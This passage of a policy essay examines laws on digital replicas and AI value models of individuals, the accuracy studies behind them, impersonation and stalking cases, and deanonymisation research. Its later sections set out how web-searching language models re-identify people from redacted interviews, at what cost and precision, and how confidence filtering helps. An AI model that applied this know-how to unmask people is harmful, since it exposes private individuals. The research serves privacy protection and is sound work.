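| Denmark, 2025 draft amendment to the Copyright Act | Appearance, voice and similar personal characteristics | Making a realistic imitation available to the public |
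| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (2024) | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Unauthorised commercial use, publishing someone's voice or likeness, and supplying tools made mainly for that |
| United States, NO FAKES bill (2025 version) | Voice and visual likeness | Publishing a highly realistic replica, and supplying tools made mainly for that |
| California and New York, contract laws in force since 2025 | Voice and likeness | Vague contract terms that let a replica replace a person's work |
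| Onwurah's Bill | Appearance, speech, knowledge, personality, values and preferences | Creating the twin |

The Danish government published its draft in the summer of 2025 and planned for it to take effect at the end of March 2026. The draft would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations that others had published, with exceptions for satire and parody. It would not prohibit making an imitation and keeping it private. Onwurah overstates the draft when she describes it as "full ownership rights" over face, voice and body. Article 226-8, the French law, punishes people who share deepfakes, though she describes it as a ban on creating them.

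Tennessee's ELVIS Act added voices to an older law protecting names and pictures, largely to protect musicians. The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. California and New York have narrower laws that cover contracts. A term that lets an employer use a digital replica in place of someone's own work is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for her.

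None of these measures would clearly cover the text model that the market research company licensed, because it has no face or voice. A company could avoid the measures by leaving both out. Most of the measures could apply if the company had a cloned voice read out Nuala's predicted views on abortion, although she might mind the predicted views more than the voice.

The law gives her name a little more protection. Tennessee protects people's names, and an older New York law bars companies from using a living person's name in advertising or trade without written consent. A New York business would be taking a risk if it offered paying customers a chance to "ask Nuala Brennan", but it could avoid that risk by calling her participant 412.

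American courts have sometimes protected more than a person's looks and voice. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let the game show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig turned letters on a game board. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but that the advertisement could still have exploited her identity under the state's common law. If a company sold a chatbot that expressed a celebrity's opinions, the celebrity might try the same argument. Nuala would find that argument much harder to make, because hardly anyone would recognise her from her views.

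Some of the contract rules would still be worth copying for value models. The NO FAKES bill would limit a living adult's licence to ten years. If a similar limit applied to text models, the company that offered Nuala €5,000 for permanent rights could buy rights lasting only until she was 68. The rule on vague terms in California and New York would help with a consent form whose only stated purpose was "research on social attitudes".

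### How well a text model can pass for someone

Replica laws are mainly concerned with deception, so leaving text out of them is harder to justify if text alone can fool people. Language models can already pass as human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, told to play a persona, for the human in 73% of games. Passing as a particular person to people who know him is harder.

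Wellyanto and colleagues call their version of it the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two unnamed players. One is the target, who behaves normally, and the other impersonates the target. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules discourage questions that only the target could answer, such as what the judge gave him for his birthday. The judge then says which player was the target.

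Twenty friends and colleagues of the author who supplied the message archive played against the team's model of him. When they had to choose between him and the model, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten more rounds without him, the model and one of his friends each tried to imitate him, and the judges chose the model in seven.

Neither result differs from chance by the usual statistical standard (p = 0.26 and p = 0.34), but with so few rounds, this doesn't show that his friends couldn't tell the difference. Getting 13 answers right out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so his friends might do no better than chance or might usually spot the model. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore call the figures suggestive and base their claims on the design of the game.

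In *IMPersona* (2025), judges who knew a person chatted with a single partner and decided whether it was human. They mistook the best system for a human in about 44% of conversations. In the Individual Turing Test, acquaintances of one volunteer ranked several possible replies by how likely he was to have written them. The systems failed to fool the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

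The designs may explain some of the difference. A judge who can compare several replies to a real message has more evidence than one who is discussing an elephant. In real life, a suspicious friend could catch a fake more easily by asking about the birthday present. But most people who get a message from a friend don't suspect anything, whereas the judges in the Personal Imitation Game knew that one player was an impostor.

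Strangers are probably easier to fool, and Nuala deals with many of them. Her sister-in-law might notice that a message sounded wrong, but a landlord, a recruiter or someone on a dating app has never read her writing and would have little reason to doubt a fluent message that got her job and home town right.

The Individual Turing Test also found that the systems that best captured the volunteer's everyday chat style were not the best at capturing his opinions and preferences. Sounding like Nuala and answering as she would are separate abilities, so a ban aimed only at convincing imitations could miss the more accurate model of her values.

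### Fraud and harassment

In July 2025, a woman in Florida gave a courier $15,000 in cash after someone who sounded like her daughter called, crying, and said she had caused a car crash. Her family believes the callers cloned the daughter's voice from videos online, though they may have used an actress. The mother knew her daughter's voice well, so knowing someone closely is not much protection against a short, frightening call.

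Replicas that only produce text can also do serious harm. Early in 2025 a man in Massachusetts agreed to plead guilty to stalking a university professor over several years. According to federal prosecutors, he had used companion sites to create chatbots that posed as her, had her home address and invited the men who chatted with them to her house. The chatbots didn't need a cloned voice, and they only had to convince people who had never met her.

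The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds evidence on sexual deepfakes of women and girls. The committee, drawn from both houses of the UK Parliament, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators cover some of the harms but none coordinates the others.

None of these cases required a model of anyone's values. The callers in Florida needed only a voice and a story. The chatbots in Massachusetts misrepresented the professor completely, and an accurate model of her would have refused to invite anyone. These incidents are good evidence for banning deceptive and sexual replicas, but much weaker evidence for banning predicted survey answers that nobody mistakes for a person.

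Fraud and stalking are already crimes, and prosecutors in Massachusetts didn't need a law about digital twins. But a ban on unauthorised replicas would let a victim act earlier. The professor could have demanded that the chatbots be removed as soon as she found them, without first showing that somebody had threatened her. She could also have had a claim against a company that ignored her demand.

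### Recommender profiles

Onwurah also wants the Bill to cover recommender profiles, such as the one a streaming service keeps on Nuala. In a July 2025 report on social media, her committee asked for a right to reset such algorithms, without success, and she presents the Bill as going one step further. In her press release, she promises a definition that covers any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences.

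Read literally, that would also cover a thermostat that has learned its owner likes the bedroom at 17 degrees. The provisional definition is narrower because the twin must simulate appearance or cognitive performance. A company could argue that its recommender does neither and only finds patterns in clicks. That argument would be weaker under the long title, which mentions modelling "preferences or behaviours". Parliament would have to choose between these versions to make clear what the Bill bans.

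Only the broad version addresses Onwurah's main complaint, that platforms model people for advertising without telling them, because few of those models talk or claim to be anyone. But if every shop, music service and map had to get explicit consent for every customer's profile, people would probably accept all the requests, as they do with cookie banners. Nuala might then approve a model that answers as her with as little thought as one that chooses her music.

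It would be better to ban only systems that answer as a particular person or state her beliefs, and to regulate recommenders by giving people the right to see, reset and switch off their profiles. The ban would apply to an advertiser that inferred a customer's religion to sell to her and recorded it as her belief. The advertiser might try to evade the ban by recording the belief as a score with a meaningless label, so regulators would have to check what the score predicts.

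General-purpose chatbots make it even harder to define what counts as a twin. Anyone can ask one how the prime minister would answer a question, and it will produce a plausible reply from what it learned in training, even though nobody built a separate model of the prime minister. If typing the question counts as creating a twin, millions of people would break the law without knowing it. If it doesn't, a court would have to explain why it is different to paste Nuala's messages into the same chatbot and ask how she would answer. The best explanation is probably that the person pasting the messages supplied private material about her.

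### Satire, biography and politics

Onwurah's examples of exemptions don't include satire, journalism or biography. Her list is open, and any British government would have to make the law compatible with the right to free expression, so she or her successors would probably add them. The Bill could copy the exemption for journalism, academic work, art and literature that already exists in UK data protection law.

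Without an exception for journalism, satire and biography, a ban would let public figures veto models of themselves. Suppose a newspaper trains a model on a minister's speeches and votes to predict which promises she will drop. The minister would refuse permission, and so would any politician with something to hide. A comedian who made a chatbot that argued like a well-known tycoon would need the tycoon's consent. Biographers have never needed permission to say what their subjects probably thought, and it would be strange to require it when they use software to help.

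The Danish draft and the American measures both protect satire and commentary, but they cover realistic pictures and recordings, where a label can remove most of the deception. A label works less well for a value model, because the model's predictions may reveal something true. For example, a model that correctly predicts a minister's undisclosed illness invades her privacy even if it is openly labelled and nobody is deceived.

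An exemption for public figures could therefore depend on what a model is built from and what it covers. A newspaper could use what a minister has said and done in office to model how she will vote, but could not use leaked messages to model her health or her marriage. Nuala was once a union representative, and a local paper might reasonably write about what she did in that role, but it would have no good reason to build a model of her from a life story she told to researchers.

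### Someone working alone

Suppose Nuala's former husband uses ten years of their messages to make a replica of her on his own laptop, so that he can rehearse arguments with her or pretend she never left. He shows it to nobody, but she may feel violated if she learns of it. A ban would give her a simple legal claim. Data protection law probably wouldn't, because it exempts household use, and the replica laws of Denmark and Tennessee wouldn't either, because he has published nothing.

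It is harder to say what he has done wrong. People have always imagined what an absent person would say, and novelists have based characters on former spouses. Software differs because it can run for years, reveal things he would never have worked out, and pass to somebody else if he sells the laptop or someone steals it. These are reasons for concern, but most depend on what happens to the model later.

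English law does punish one kind of private creation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one, even if the maker never shares it. Parliament accepted that making the image wronged the person shown. But such an image is easy to recognise, and few people have a good excuse for making one. A replica is harder to judge, because a folder of old messages and a sentence of instructions could be a shadow twin, an attempt to grieve or the notes for a memoir.

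Enforcement would be weak in all these cases. The police would have to search his laptop, and they would need a reason to suspect him. They might get one if he boasted about the model or used it against her, but by then harassment law might also apply. Looking for unauthorised twins on people's own computers would require the kind of surveillance Onwurah objects to.

The law can do more about the services that private builders use. A company that hosts chatbots can act on complaints, check whether a persona has the name and address of a private individual, and keep records of who set it up. Tennessee's rule on tools is a possible model because it covers only tools whose main purpose is to produce an unauthorised voice or likeness. A version for text would cover a site that advertised copies of users' former partners, but not general-purpose chatbots.

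Legislators would also have to decide who "creates" a twin when a customer supplies the messages and a company's software builds it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful AI developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. It wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible. For a hosted service that would usually be the company, but nobody is in that position when an open model runs on a laptop. In that case, a ban's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to get enough material about the person, which a former husband, for example, already has.

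## How much personal data an accurate model needs

A former husband may need far less than ten years of messages to build a working model of someone's values. If a few facts about Nuala were enough, a ban would be very hard to enforce, and nobody could justify asking about her illness or her brother's arrest. If a working model requires a whole life story, most private builders will fail, and a university has a reason to ask for that much.

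The four views differ on whether such intimate material is worth collecting. Supporters of controlled access can defend a two-hour interview as a way of treating people as individuals, since a model given only Nuala's age, gender and politics will probably answer with a stereotype. Under the ownership argument, she has reason to add still more, because Jurcys and colleagues think a unique combination of records makes a twin valuable. In data protection law, the GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a controller to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose, so the university would have to explain why a shorter interview wouldn't do. Onwurah's ban would apply however little data the builder used.

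### What the Stanford interviews added

The best evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who gave one language model different amounts of information about the same 1,052 people. Each participant gave an interview and then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey on subjects such as government spending, race and religion. Participants also filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

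When participants took the General Social Survey (GSS) twice, they chose the same answer both times in 79.5% of cases. It would be unfair to mark a model down for failing to predict answers that participants themselves would change.

To test the model, the researchers withheld a participant's answer to a question and had the model predict it. A prediction counted only if it matched her choice exactly. They dropped 27 questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, such as whether she was born in the United States, which left 150 questions.

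| What the model had to go on | Answers matched | Out of 150 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 89 |
| A short paragraph the participant wrote about herself | 59.7% | 90 |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 91 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 101 |
| A factual summary of the interview | 68.7% | 103 |
| Her other survey answers | 69.3% | 104 |
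| The whole interview | 69.4% | 104 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 109 |
| The same, after training on other participants | 75.2% | 113 |
| The participant herself, two weeks later | 79.5% | 119 |

A short self-description helped as little as five demographic facts, so a stranger who had only Nuala's dating profile would probably learn little about her politics. The interview raised accuracy by nine percentage points, or 13 to 14 more correct answers out of 150.

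The questionnaire did as well as the interview overall, but interviews were better for predicting answers about work, religion and well-being, while the questionnaire was better for attitudes such as confidence in institutions. Using both closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic model's accuracy and the participants' own consistency. The questionnaire's result may be slightly inflated, because the model was given answers to closely related questions. When it predicted a participant's view of sex before marriage, for instance, it had her view of sex between young teenagers.

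The highest score came from an open model whose training included other participants' answers to the question it was tested on. A model trained the same way but given only demographic facts scored 62.2%. The extra accuracy therefore required both detailed material about the participant and the answers of about 840 other people.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

The study is better known for the 85% figure in its 2024 version. That figure is normalised accuracy, which Park and colleagues calculated by dividing the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again and a model gets 68% of their answers right, its normalised accuracy is 85%.

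A model that matches 68% of answers looks worse than it is if nobody could be expected to match more than about 80%, so there is good reason to divide its score by that ceiling. But the ratio also makes a very simple method look impressive. With the 2026 figures, the interview model scores 87% on this scale, the demographic model 76%, and a program that always gives the most common answer 75%. The 2026 version is clearly better because it puts the raw figures first.

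Twins built from Twin-2K-500, Columbia University's public dataset, had a similar relative accuracy of 88%, based on a raw accuracy of 72%. The first study of these twins didn't compare them with models that had only demographic facts.

### A fifth of the interview

In an exploratory test, Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, equivalent to 96 of the 120 minutes. The share of the interview's benefit that survived is the shortened interview's gain over demographics, divided by the full interview's gain:

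(67.1 − 60.4) ÷ (69.4 − 60.4) = 6.7 ÷ 9.0 ≈ 0.74

Interviews shortened to about 1,300 words per person kept roughly three-quarters of the benefit. The other 5,200 words improved the prediction of only three or four answers in 150. For personality, the shortened interviews kept about 70% of the benefit.

This is strong evidence that two hours is more than many purposes require, but it doesn't show that a 24-minute interview would work as well. A random fifth of a long conversation still touches on many parts of a person's life. A real 24-minute interview would have to skip some of them, and people may need time before they talk openly. But an interviewer who knew what the model was for could choose questions that produce more useful material than a random sample does.

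The university also can't learn from random removal which passages it could do without. Nuala's account of her multiple sclerosis might be irrelevant to most of her opinions, or it might explain her views on health spending, disability benefits and assisted dying. To find out, researchers would have to remove the sensitive passages deliberately and compare the results.

The factual summaries kept about 92% of the benefit. The team had a language model turn each transcript into bullet points, which removed the participant's way of speaking. An operator could therefore delete the recording and transcript soon after the interview and lose little accuracy. This would protect Nuala's voice and turns of phrase, but the summary could still record her illness and her brother's arrest, and it would be quicker to search than the transcript.

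### What people do with money

Richer data didn't help with the economic games. In one of them, a participant received $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger. The researchers tripled that amount, and the stranger decided how much to return. On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic model's average error across the five games was 0.27, and the error of the model with both the interview and the survey answers was 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

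The models also underestimated how much money participants would send in this game. Participants sent 68% of their money on average, but the model with the most information predicted 52%. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and which values they express, but may not show how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

A pollster who wants a value model to predict what Nuala would say about trusting strangers has some reason to ask for her life story. A lender who wants to predict whether she would repay a loan has much less reason, because on this evidence her story might not improve predictions of conduct at all.

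### A less favourable result

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used more text but produced much less accurate models. Its 19 new studies of Twin-2K-500 participants covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring algorithms. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, over half of them from personality tests.

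Each prediction's score depended on its distance from the person's real answer. On a seven-point scale, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83. The digital twins averaged 0.748. Models given 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. A language model given no information about the person averaged 0.734.

The twins were somewhat better than the demographic models at predicting how people differ. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.20 with the real ones, against 0.145 for the demographic models. At 0.20, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation between people. Twins can also rank people correctly and still be wrong about each of them. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, and their twins predict 3 and 5, the order is right but both predictions are a point too high.

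More of the same data probably would not have helped much. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full set of answers. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may contain little information about these outcomes.

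The AAAS journal *Science Advances* has since published the study. The AAAS press release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the twins as performing more like generic AI personas than like the people they represent.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of language model probably explains little of the difference between the studies, although Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 and the latest Stanford results come from Claude Opus 5.5. When Park and colleagues used the older GPT-4o, the interview raised accuracy from 56.2% to 65.6%, a slightly larger gain than with the newer model. The Columbia team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got its best results overall from GPT-4.1.

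How the teams measured accuracy explains more of the difference between their results. The Columbia team compared its twins with a baseline that included religion, income and education, while Stanford's demographic model used only five facts. The two teams also calculated correlations differently. For its main personality results, the Stanford team took one person at a time and measured how well the model predicted which of her traits were high and which were low. The interview model scored 0.83 by that measure. The same model scores 0.56 when the correlation measures how well it predicts which people score higher than others on a given trait, as in the Columbia study.

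Even when the Stanford team compared people with each other, its GSS correlations were around 0.6, three times the Columbia figure. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. The GSS covers politics, religion and family, which the Stanford interview also covered at length, whereas personality tests are little help in predicting what someone thinks of a hiring algorithm. The economic games support this explanation, because the interviews contained little about how people would play them and didn't help to predict their choices.

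*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that digital twins predicted personality nearly as well from the few earlier answers most closely related to it as from all the available data. On Twin-2K-500's decision-making tasks, most correlations between twins and people were below 0.30, similar to what the Columbia team found.

Park and colleagues also tested their own models for the faults that the Columbia team had described, and found several. Their demographic model agreed with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, but with the person only 61% of the time. When given the person's interview and survey answers, their model agreed with the uninformed model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Richer data roughly halved seven of eight statistical distortions, such as answers that vary too little from person to person.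 It did not reduce the eighth, a tendency to play the games more selfishly or calculatingly than people do.

### Material about the wrong subject

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether what a model learns about someone on one subject helps with another. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). The model then had to predict what each person believed and how new facts would change their mind. For example, it had to predict how a participant's view of cameras would change if the footage were kept for only two days.

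GPT-4o identified people's current beliefs 74.7% of the time when it had an interview with them on the relevant subject, compared with 58.5% when it had only demographic facts. When the interview with the same person was on a different subject, its accuracy was 58.6%, practically the same as with demographic facts alone.

Predicting changes of mind was harder. The best model got 68.6% of these questions right, while people matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time. The models tended to predict that people would keep their old opinions. When GPT-4o correctly predicted that someone's view of healthcare would change, it usually got the direction right.

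Longer interviews did not steadily improve predictions. They seemed to help with current beliefs, by up to 5.2 points, but the study was too small to confirm this. For changes of mind, they shifted the results by at most one point. On two of the three subjects, longer interviews also made a model more confident in its wrong predictions.

Picking out the useful parts of an interview automatically is difficult, however. When software gave the model only the five passages that seemed most relevant, the model predicted changes of mind correctly 52% of the time, compared with 60% when it also had the full interview. An operator who wants to minimise data needs to test which passages matter, because those that look relevant may leave out the participant's main reason.

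This evidence comes from 54 people, only 13 of whom gave usable repeat answers, and covers just three questions about American policy. But it fits the larger studies well. How relevant the material is to the question seems to matter more than how much of it there is.

### What a builder could justify collecting

When data collection is intrusive, lawyers usually ask whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose (necessity) and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion that remains (proportionality). Both answers depend on what the model is for.

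A researcher who wants only averages has the weakest case for collecting life stories. The Columbia twins differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary), which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. By the same rough calculation, Stanford's best prompted model, which was off by 0.16 on the GSS, is about as accurate as asking 40. Asking 40 people one question is cheaper and far less intrusive than interviewing a thousand people for two hours each.

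The long interview makes more sense if the models will answer hundreds of different questions. Park and colleagues recommend it in that case because rich material is expensive to collect. But a university that needs more uses to justify the expense will find it harder to get consent for specific purposes.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) describes a test that could help settle whether the personal data behind a twin is necessary. The test hid some of the human answers in finished experiments from Twin-2K-500 and checked whether the twins' predictions could make up for the lost precision. A builder whose twins failed such a test would struggle to argue that the data behind them was necessary.

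A builder who wants to predict one person's attitudes should start with a questionnaire. In the Stanford study, the questionnaire did as well as the interview, and it needn't include any story about a brother. Adding the interview to the questionnaire improved the prediction of about five answers in 150. That gain might justify asking Nuala about Declan's arrest in a study of how families experience policing, but probably not in a study of attitudes to housing.

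A university could also interview 50 volunteers in full first, measure which topics improve the predictions, and ask everyone else only about those. The volunteers would give up more privacy than the others, so the university should tell them that and pay them more.

Personal data can be relevant to a model without being proportionate to collect. Nuala's multiple sclerosis would be highly relevant to the insurance advertiser, because it might predict how she would react to an advertisement for health cover. Using it would make the model more useful to the company but also more intrusive for her. For a hospital that needs to know whether she would want a ventilator, the benefit could justify very personal questions, but they should be about illness, dependence and death, because her views on a subject like immigration would add little.

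Data minimisation can also go too far. If an operator kept only five demographic facts about Nuala, the result would be a demographic persona, even if the operator called it a model of her and claimed to have respected her privacy. An operator that can't justify collecting enough data to represent her reasonably well should stick to modelling groups.

### When the model is wrong

An accurate model can harm Nuala by revealing what she wanted to keep private, and an inaccurate one can harm her because people may treat her as someone she isn't. The second harm can happen even if she consented to every question and no data leaks.

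Stanford's best prompted model missed about 41 of the 150 answers, and a reader of its output couldn't easily tell which ones. Asking again doesn't help, because the models usually repeat their answers, which an employer could easily mistake for a sign of accuracy. When Park and colleagues ran the same models twice, they got the same GSS answer about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for people.

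Many of the errors also make people's attitudes fit their political ideology more closely than they really do. In the Stanford sample, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26, compared with 0.38 in the best prompted model and 0.57 in the demographic model. If Nuala, a former union representative who left the church, favours long prison sentences, a model is likely to miss it because that opinion doesn't fit the rest of her profile. Yet the opinions that set her apart from similar people are the main reason to consult a model of her in particular.

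Medical questions are a particular worry. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in one scenario, but Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% among the twins from five language models. In another experiment, described in *Twin-2K-500*, all the twins rated a medical decision favourably whichever version of the story they received, and the paper raises the possibility that twins trust the medical profession more than people do. If a hospital consulted such a model about an unconscious patient, the model might predict that she would accept a treatment she would have refused, and staff would have little reason to doubt the prediction if it agreed with their own advice.

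Twins may even mispredict what people think about being modelled. The people modelled by the Columbia twins found targeted online advertising more intrusive, and were less willing to accept algorithms in hiring, than their twins predicted. A company that used twins to find out whether its customers minded being profiled could therefore underestimate their objections.

Models may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the Stanford study, richer data narrowed the accuracy gaps between education and income groups to about the size of the differences in how consistently those groups answered. A poor model may therefore be most likely to misrepresent people who already have the least influence, and reducing that unfairness is one of the better arguments for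 collecting more data.

Operators can reduce the harm without collecting more data. Park and colleagues had their models estimate the probability of each answer for 200 participants, and the estimates were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. So that readers know Nuala may well disagree with a policy, an operator could report that she has a 70% chance of supporting it, instead of having the model write "I support it" in her voice.

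An operator may prefer to respond to complaints about errors by asking for more data. It should first have to show that the extra data improves predictions on the subject in dispute. Otherwise Nuala could give up more privacy for a model that is just as wrong and, if it behaves like the models Li and colleagues tested, more confident.

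## Whether interviews and survey answers can be made anonymous

If the university could make Nuala's interview truly anonymous, most of the conditions discussed so far would be unnecessary. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, nobody could trace a wrong or embarrassing prediction back to her, and a two-hour interview would be much easier to justify. Researchers have long tried to make data anonymous by deleting names and addresses. Whether this works depends on how distinctive the remaining material is and whether someone can connect it to a name.

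### How many answers single someone out

Suppose a survey contains only yes-or-no questions that each split the public evenly, and no answer helps to predict another. One question divides people into two groups, two into four, and *k* into 2^*k*. Twenty-eight questions allow about 268 million sets of answers, roughly one for every adult in the United States. Ireland has about four million adults, so 22 questions would be enough to allow roughly one set for each of them.

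Some people would still give the same answers by chance. After 28 questions, about 37% of American adults would have a unique set of answers, and five more questions would raise that to 97%.

Real questions identify people less efficiently than evenly split ones. An answer given by a share *p* of the population provides as much identifying information as log₂(1/*p*) evenly split answers. If 90% of people agree on something, asking about it provides on average only 47% as much information as an evenly split question, though the few who disagree are easier to identify. If one adult in 500 has multiple sclerosis, knowing that Nuala has it provides as much information as about nine evenly split answers.

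Correlated answers also reveal less. Someone who has left the church is more likely to support abortion rights, so her answer on abortion adds little to what her answer on religion already revealed. If earlier answers predict each new one with 90% accuracy, it takes about 60 questions to provide as much information as 28 independent, evenly split ones. But long surveys have more than enough questions. Even if each provided only a fifth as much information as an evenly split question, the 150 General Social Survey questions in the Stanford study would be enough to make most people's answers unique.

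Even if a set of answers is unique, identifying participant 412 as Nuala requires a second source that contains both her name and some of the same information. No public register records what Irish people think of long prison sentences, but an employer could create such a source by asking her to take the survey again. Although she would probably change about a fifth of her answers, as the Stanford participants did, her old record would probably still be the closest match.

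An interview is easier to connect to a name than survey answers are, because it contains many facts that other people have also recorded. A union's website may list the interviewee as a former representative, or a local newspaper may have reported their court case.

### Two older attacks

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, trace their work to two well-known results. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender was unique for 87% of Americans. She had already found the governor of Massachusetts in a set of hospital records without names by matching such details against the electoral roll. Later that decade, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had published without names to reviews on the film site IMDb, where some people used their own names. They needed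 only a handful of films per person, and the ratings didn't have to agree exactly.

Both attacks relied on data arranged in columns. A skilled investigator could also identify someone from a life story, but it might take hours, so it was rarely worth doing. Language models that can search the web have removed much of the protection this effort gave.

### The interviews Anthropic released

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The participants were 1,000 members of the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

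The computer scientist Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists from their interviews. A language model found 24 who had mentioned published work, and a second model searched the web for publications that fitted their descriptions. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee to a small group, but some matches were to a thesis, which has one author.

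Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised anyone who wanted anonymity not to share identifying information. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent in the dataset's description, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

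Consent to publication is a serious defence, and better than a false promise of anonymity. But the interviewer told the workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". The scientists could hardly have followed the advice, because the interviewer began by asking them to describe a recent research project, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail. Some scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

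### Precision and recall

Lermen and colleagues used a different system to try to identify people in the same collection. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and the system proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of those names to be correct, but nobody outside Anthropic can check them against a list of participants.

Researchers tested whether a model with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave the model a summary of what each person had written. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

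Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of all targets that the attacker names correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. An attacker who guesses only when sure will have high precision and low recall. Recall measures how likely an attacker is to find Nuala. When precision is low, someone else may get the blame for what she said.

Precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all. Call that share π. Let *T* be the share of findable people whom the attacker names correctly, *M* the share of them given a wrong name, and *F* the share of unfindable people who get a name anyway. Then:

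Precision = π*T* ÷ (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose an attacker names 60% of findable people correctly and 5% incorrectly, and also gives a name to 5% of the people who can't be found. Precision, the share of those names that are correct, is 92% if everyone can be found but falls to 55% if only one person in ten can be. An attacker can avoid this drop by guessing less often. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that their method could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the findable users, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

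People who say more are easier to identify. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A shorter interview therefore protects Nuala by leaving fewer details to match, whereas a long one still contains those details after her name is deleted.

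### Interviews with a known answer

Wen and Li (2026) created an answer key in *AGENTDOXX* by making up interviews with real people. They used 822 people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. A language model wrote an interview about each person's use of AI at work, based on facts from the page but without names or other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

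Wen and Li tested 15 setups using various language models. The best five named between 47% and 48% of the people, taking an average of 41 seconds to just over four minutes per person. Two of the five used open models, which anyone can run without going through a company that might refuse the request or notice a pattern of misuse. Three open models also named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, because they had learned enough about those people in training.

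The models' confidence ratings helped distinguish correct names from wrong ones. When Wen and Li counted only high-confidence claims, precision in the six strongest setups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could run a thousand interviews through such a system and look only at the names with high confidence ratings.

These results come from people who are easy to find. Everyone in Wen and Li's sample had chosen to appear in public under their own name, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads or professors. The Hacker News test has the same bias, since its users had published a link to their real identity. Averaged over all the setups, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors in Wen and Li's sample but only 6% of the actors. Universities publish what each professor works on, while many actors share the credits for the same film.

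Wen and Li also tested all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, a less selected group. They counted a match only if the system named the same person in at least three of four attempts, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some of these may be wrong, but the true number could also be higher because they mostly used a small model and a strict rule.

There is probably less online about an ambulance dispatcher like Nuala than about a professor, so a stranger might well fail to identify her. But her interview gives a searcher much more information than Wen and Li's interviews do. In one of their transcripts, the interviewee says about 800 words, all about work, while the Stanford transcripts average 6,500 words and cover family, health and trouble with the police.

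None of these studies tested the people most likely to recognise her. A colleague who read the transcript could identify her without software, because he would already know a 58-year-old dispatcher in Sligo who used to be a union representative. He would then learn that she has multiple sclerosis.

### Masking, paraphrasing and false details

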